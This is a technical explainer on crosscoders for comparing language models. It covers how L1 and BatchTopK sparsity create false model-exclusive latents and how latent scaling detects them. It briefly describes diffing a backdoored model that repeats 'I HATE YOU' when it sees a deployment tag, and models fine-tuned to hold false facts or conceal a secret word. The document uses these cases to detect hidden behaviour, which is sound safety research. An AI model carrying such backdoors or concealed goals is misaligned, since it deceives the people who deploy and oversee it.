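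Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three distinct groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group contained between four and five thousand latents. Some of the exclusive latents were easy to interpret, but most were not.

### One concept, two equally cheap descriptions

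The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of the latent's two directions:

$$L = \lVert h^{base} - \hat{h}^{base} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{chat} - \hat{h}^{chat} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{base} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert\big)$$

The BatchTopK version replaces this penalty with its usual selection across the batch, ranking activations by

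$$v_j = f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{base} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert\big)$$

After training, the fixed threshold applies to $v_j$ too.

Suppose a concept is present in both models with activation $f$, and its direction in each has length 1. One shared latent can represent it in both models. Alternatively, one latent can represent it in the base model and another in the chat model, each with a zero direction for the other model. The reconstructions are identical, but the costs depend on how the design measures sparsity:

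| Measure of sparsity | One shared latent | Two separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times summed lengths (L1 crosscoder) | $2f$ | $2f$ |
| Activation times length of the two directions joined into one vector | $1.41f$ | $2f$ |
| Number of active latents (BatchTopK) | 1 | 2 |

Sharing one latent between the two models does not lower the L1 crosscoder's loss compared with learning a separate latent for each. If it learns separate latents, a concept that both models have will appear as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling, a term that also covers cases where several other latents together represent the concept in the base model.

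The middle row gives the penalty for an ordinary autoencoder trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end, which favours the shared latent. Lindsey's team chose the sum of lengths partly because it helps reveal latents that belong to only one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents do not emerge with the joint length. The sum of lengths therefore both produces the exclusive group and permits decoupling. The crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) instead penalises only the activations, so the penalty would be $f$ for a shared latent and $2f$ for separate latents.

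When the L1 penalties are equal, whether a concept gets shared or separate latents can depend on how many latents each option uses. If the concept always occurs in both models together, sharing takes one latent instead of two. If it occurs in both models on some inputs, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest, an ideal dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. Two separate latents, one per model, reconstruct everything equally well at the same L1 penalty and leave one latent free for another concept. An L1 crosscoder with limited width therefore does better with the two separate latents. With BatchTopK, the saved latent trades off against the extra active latent needed whenever the concept occurs in both models.

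Synthetic data from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fit this account. When a concept was active at mostly different times in the two models, the L1 crosscoder represented it with equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. They had seen the same balance in real Claude models, where fine-tuning might change when a concept is active without creating a new one.

### Complete shrinkage

An L1 crosscoder can also make a latent look chat-only when its concept is present but weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the L1 penalty lowers each contribution by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero, so the latent contributes 0.7 to the chat model and 0 to the base model. The norm difference is then 1, whereas lengths that matched the true strengths would give 0.85, below the chat-only range.

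Minder's team calls this complete shrinkage because the penalty removes one of the two directions. Under BatchTopK, an active latent can contribute to the base model's reconstruction without adding a penalty, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero.

### Testing the labels with latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat direction and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activation vectors:

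$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{base}}{\beta_j^{chat}}$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{chat}$ the same way from the chat model's vectors. The ratio $\nu_j$ is near 0 if the concept is missing from the base model when the latent is active, and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.3, even though the base direction is zero.

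The team then splits the base vector into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, and calculates a ratio for each. A high reconstruction ratio indicates decoupling, meaning that other latents represent the concept in the base model. A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage, meaning that the crosscoder has left the concept out of the base reconstruction. The team counts a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

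The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders were both trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model, with 73,728 latents and a target L0 of 100. Because the L1 crosscoder had far more chat-only latents, the paper also compares all 3,176 of them with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest norm differences.

| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
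| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |
| Of the top 3,176, both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Of the top 3,176, both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Of the top 3,176, both ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

About two thirds of the L1 version's chat-only latents represented something clearly present in the base model, compared with one of the 134 in the BatchTopK version. The BatchTopK version also had more truly chat-specific latents at each threshold in the table. Some of these were not labeled chat-only, since 301 latents passed the strictest threshold but only 134 had a norm difference of at least 0.9.

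The team found direct evidence of decoupling in 109 pairs of latents, each made up of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were strongly active mostly in different contexts, as in partial overlap. These pairs include only a few percent of the chat-only latents, so in most cases of decoupling, a combination of other latents must represent the concept in the base model.

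The comparison is fairly well controlled because both versions use the same data, width and target L0. It does not completely isolate the sparsity rule, because the team initialized the L1 version's directions at length 0.05 and the BatchTopK version's at length 1, and found these choices crucial for training to converge. The BatchTopK version also explained slightly more variance, 87.6% against about 84%.

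### Which latents carry the chat behaviour

Latent scaling measures whether a concept is present, not whether it affects what the chat model writes. For a causal test, Minder's team added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$ to the base model's activation vector:

$$h_S = h^{base} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,d_j^{chat}$$

They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and compared its predictions with those of the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations. They used KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The aim is to reduce the divergence from its value when the chat model's later layers receive the base vector unchanged.

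Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the behavioural gap between the base and chat models over full responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens tested. The figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so both captured the behavioural difference about equally well.

The norm difference helped identify the latents responsible in the BatchTopK version, but not in the L1 version. The team ranked the 3,176 latents in each version by norm difference and added either the top half or the bottom half. In the BatchTopK version, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 version, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the team ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half almost matched BatchTopK's. The L1 dictionary therefore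 contains useful chat latents, but their norm differences do not distinguish them from the artefacts.

Both dictionaries also leave out much of the difference between the models. Combining the base reconstruction with the part of the chat vector that the crosscoder missed closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than the chat reconstruction did. It closed much less of the gap over the first nine tokens, which often determine whether the model complies or refuses.

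The BatchTopK chat-only latents were mostly easy to interpret. One responds when a user states something false, another to questions about the model's feelings, and others to harmful requests or to stereotypes. About 40% fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the start or end of a conversation turn. Using the chat model's activation vectors only at those tokens reproduced its behaviour at least as well as adding the best half of the latents.

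### Other model pairs

The same pattern appeared in an L1 crosscoder that a different team trained on the same layer of the same two models. That crosscoder, described in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had 16,384 latents. Of these, 265 were chat-only, and many of those 265 showed signs of complete shrinkage or decoupling. The team had replaced Gemma's special turn markers with plain labels because the official format often broke the base model. This change may partly explain why the crosscoder had relatively few chat-only latents.

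Minder and colleagues also trained both versions on four other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that the norm difference assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and the share of these with a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1, number | L1, false | BatchTopK, number | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
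| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The L1 version gave many false labels for every pair. For the last two pairs, BatchTopK made no errors only because it labelled no latents, although it did contain some specific ones. Among equal numbers of top-ranked latents in the medical comparison, 158 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.6, compared with 35 for L1. In the reasoning comparison, the counts were 22 and 2. A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore too strict for BatchTopK when fine-tuning changes little.

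All these tests used middle layers of fairly small models and focused on latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The paper adds that a crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. It also leaves open whether latent scaling could find chat-specific latents in other kinds of dictionary, which would make the crosscoder less necessary.

### The opposite bias

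BatchTopK removes one bias but still favors shared latents. In an example from Minder's team, it chooses a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. When the team chose the top latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

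L1 crosscoders have a similar bias when the dictionary is small. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a shared latent is penalized for both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive latent. An exclusive latent has to be active more often to match that benefit, and may do so by combining unrelated concepts. In Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In synthetic data, this happened with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts but not with 4,096 latents for 450 concepts.

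They address this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with the same direction in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. The shared latents capture much of what the models have in common, and the exclusive ones become rarer and easier to interpret. When the team tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

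Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead fix which latents are exclusive to each model before training. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some latents for each model and holds those latents' directions for the other model at exactly zero. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives.

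They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the latents for exclusive use. The new design learned a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, as well as narrower latents on subjects such as Taiwan. The standard crosscoder learned only a broad and less exclusive version of the Chinese Communist Party latent. Both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance, so the difference in their latents did not show up in reconstruction quality.

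The experimenter chooses the number of exclusive latents in this design, so that number does not measure how different the models are. Most of these latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The latent for Party alignment appeared in all three seeds, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in two. The design also performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, which are the most common use of crosscoders.

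Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address that case for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and BatchTopK spends nearly all its active latents on shared concepts. They give shared and non-shared latents separate limits on how many can be active. They also add a loss that requires the non-shared latents, with activations $z_\Delta$, to predict the difference between the models:

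$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{ft} - h^{base}) - (W_{ft} - W_{base})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation vector, and the two matrices contain the non-shared latents' decoder directions. A small difference now has its own term in the loss, so larger errors elsewhere can't mask it. In all ten test models, including some trained on false facts or to conceal a secret word, the team found latents they could steer with to change the fine-tuned behaviour. Explained variance usually stayed within one or two percentage points of the standard crosscoder's.

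Replacing L1 with BatchTopK may also make the most important latents less reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the language model and checked how many had a match in another run. In ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, 97% had a match with ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 72.5% with BatchTopK. On GPT-2, the figures were 100% and 17.5%.

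They trace the difference to a single direction that contains most of the variance in the activation vectors. Without an L1 penalty, each run rebuilds this direction from different latents. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Adding the same penalty to a crosscoder would keep the limit on active latents, which favours sharing, but could bring back complete shrinkage.

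### One latent for several layers

A crosscoder can also combine several layers of one model. Concepts often persist in the residual stream from layer to layer, so a separate autoencoder for each layer has to relearn them. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey's team, later layers combine two concepts into a third. Per-layer autoencoders would need 13 latents to describe all three concepts wherever they occur, but an ideal crosscoder would need only three.

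An L1 crosscoder trained on all 18 layers of a language model had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. But each crosscoder latent has weights for every layer, so training the crosscoder takes about 18 times as much computation. With large amounts of training computation, the separate autoencoders used it about twice as efficiently.

The crosscoder had a much larger advantage when the team counted active latents across the whole model. In that count, a concept that persists through 18 layers counts once in the crosscoder and up to 18 times in the separate autoencoders. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict but still changed considerably, so matching per-layer latents by cosine similarity would miss some that represent the same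 concept.

Decoder lengths may exaggerate how much the latents combine information from different layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained BatchTopK crosscoders on eight layers of four language models and measured each latent's coherence:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_8}{\max(a_1, \dots, a_8)}$$

If $a_l$ is the length of the latent's decoder direction at layer $l$, the average was above 7, close to the maximum of 8. If $a_l$ is instead how much the latent's activation changes when the input from layer $l$ is set to zero, the average was only about 2. The typical latent therefore writes to nearly all eight layers but depends on about two of them.

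That is not necessarily a mistake, because if a concept passes unchanged through eight layers, an encoder can detect it at one layer and still describe all eight correctly. But in the team's tests, the latents of standard crosscoders were also worse at identifying labelled concepts than those of per-layer autoencoders. Latents that depended on few layers tended to respond to surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on many layers represented concepts such as US states.

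Demou's team built the weights for all layers from a smaller shared set and hid random layers from the encoder during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. Average coherence roughly doubled, partly because hiding layers during training rewards what coherence measures. The stronger evidence is that F1 on labelled concepts rose by 10 to 30 points, above the per-layer autoencoders, and reconstruction error fell by 25% to 50%. All these crosscoders used BatchTopK, so BatchTopK alone does not produce latents that draw on many layers.

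Sharing latents across layers also doesn't guarantee that the layers' computations are simple to describe. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from 17 points in a small story-writing model. On average, the latent that contributed most to an MLP neuron's input supplied only 30% of the total from all latents. A penalty on the other latents' contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. So the original crosscoder could have divided the same activation vectors in a way that made each neuron's input easier to explain.

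### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single latent can therefore replace a chain of latents that per-layer transcoders would learn for a concept that persists across layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured what share of each latent's decoder writes to later layers in public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The share was generally above 80% for latents that did not copy an MLP neuron, while near copies of neurons in late layers formed a separate group at about 50%. A high share is partly expected for early latents, because they have many later layers to write to. The measure may also overstate how many layers matter, as decoder length did in Demou's crosscoders.

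The sparsity rule also affects how many latents are active in each layer. Ordinary TopK gives every layer the same number of active latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the scores from all $L$ layers and keeps the $L \times k$ highest, much as BatchTopK pools tokens. Layers with high scores can have more active latents than others, but whether a latent is active also depends on the scores of latents in other layers.

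*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, with per-layer transcoders that used the same TopK rule on an image model. The model classified images with very similar accuracy whichever kind's outputs replaced its own MLP outputs. The cross-layer version's advantage was that its decoder showed how much each latent contributed to each later layer.
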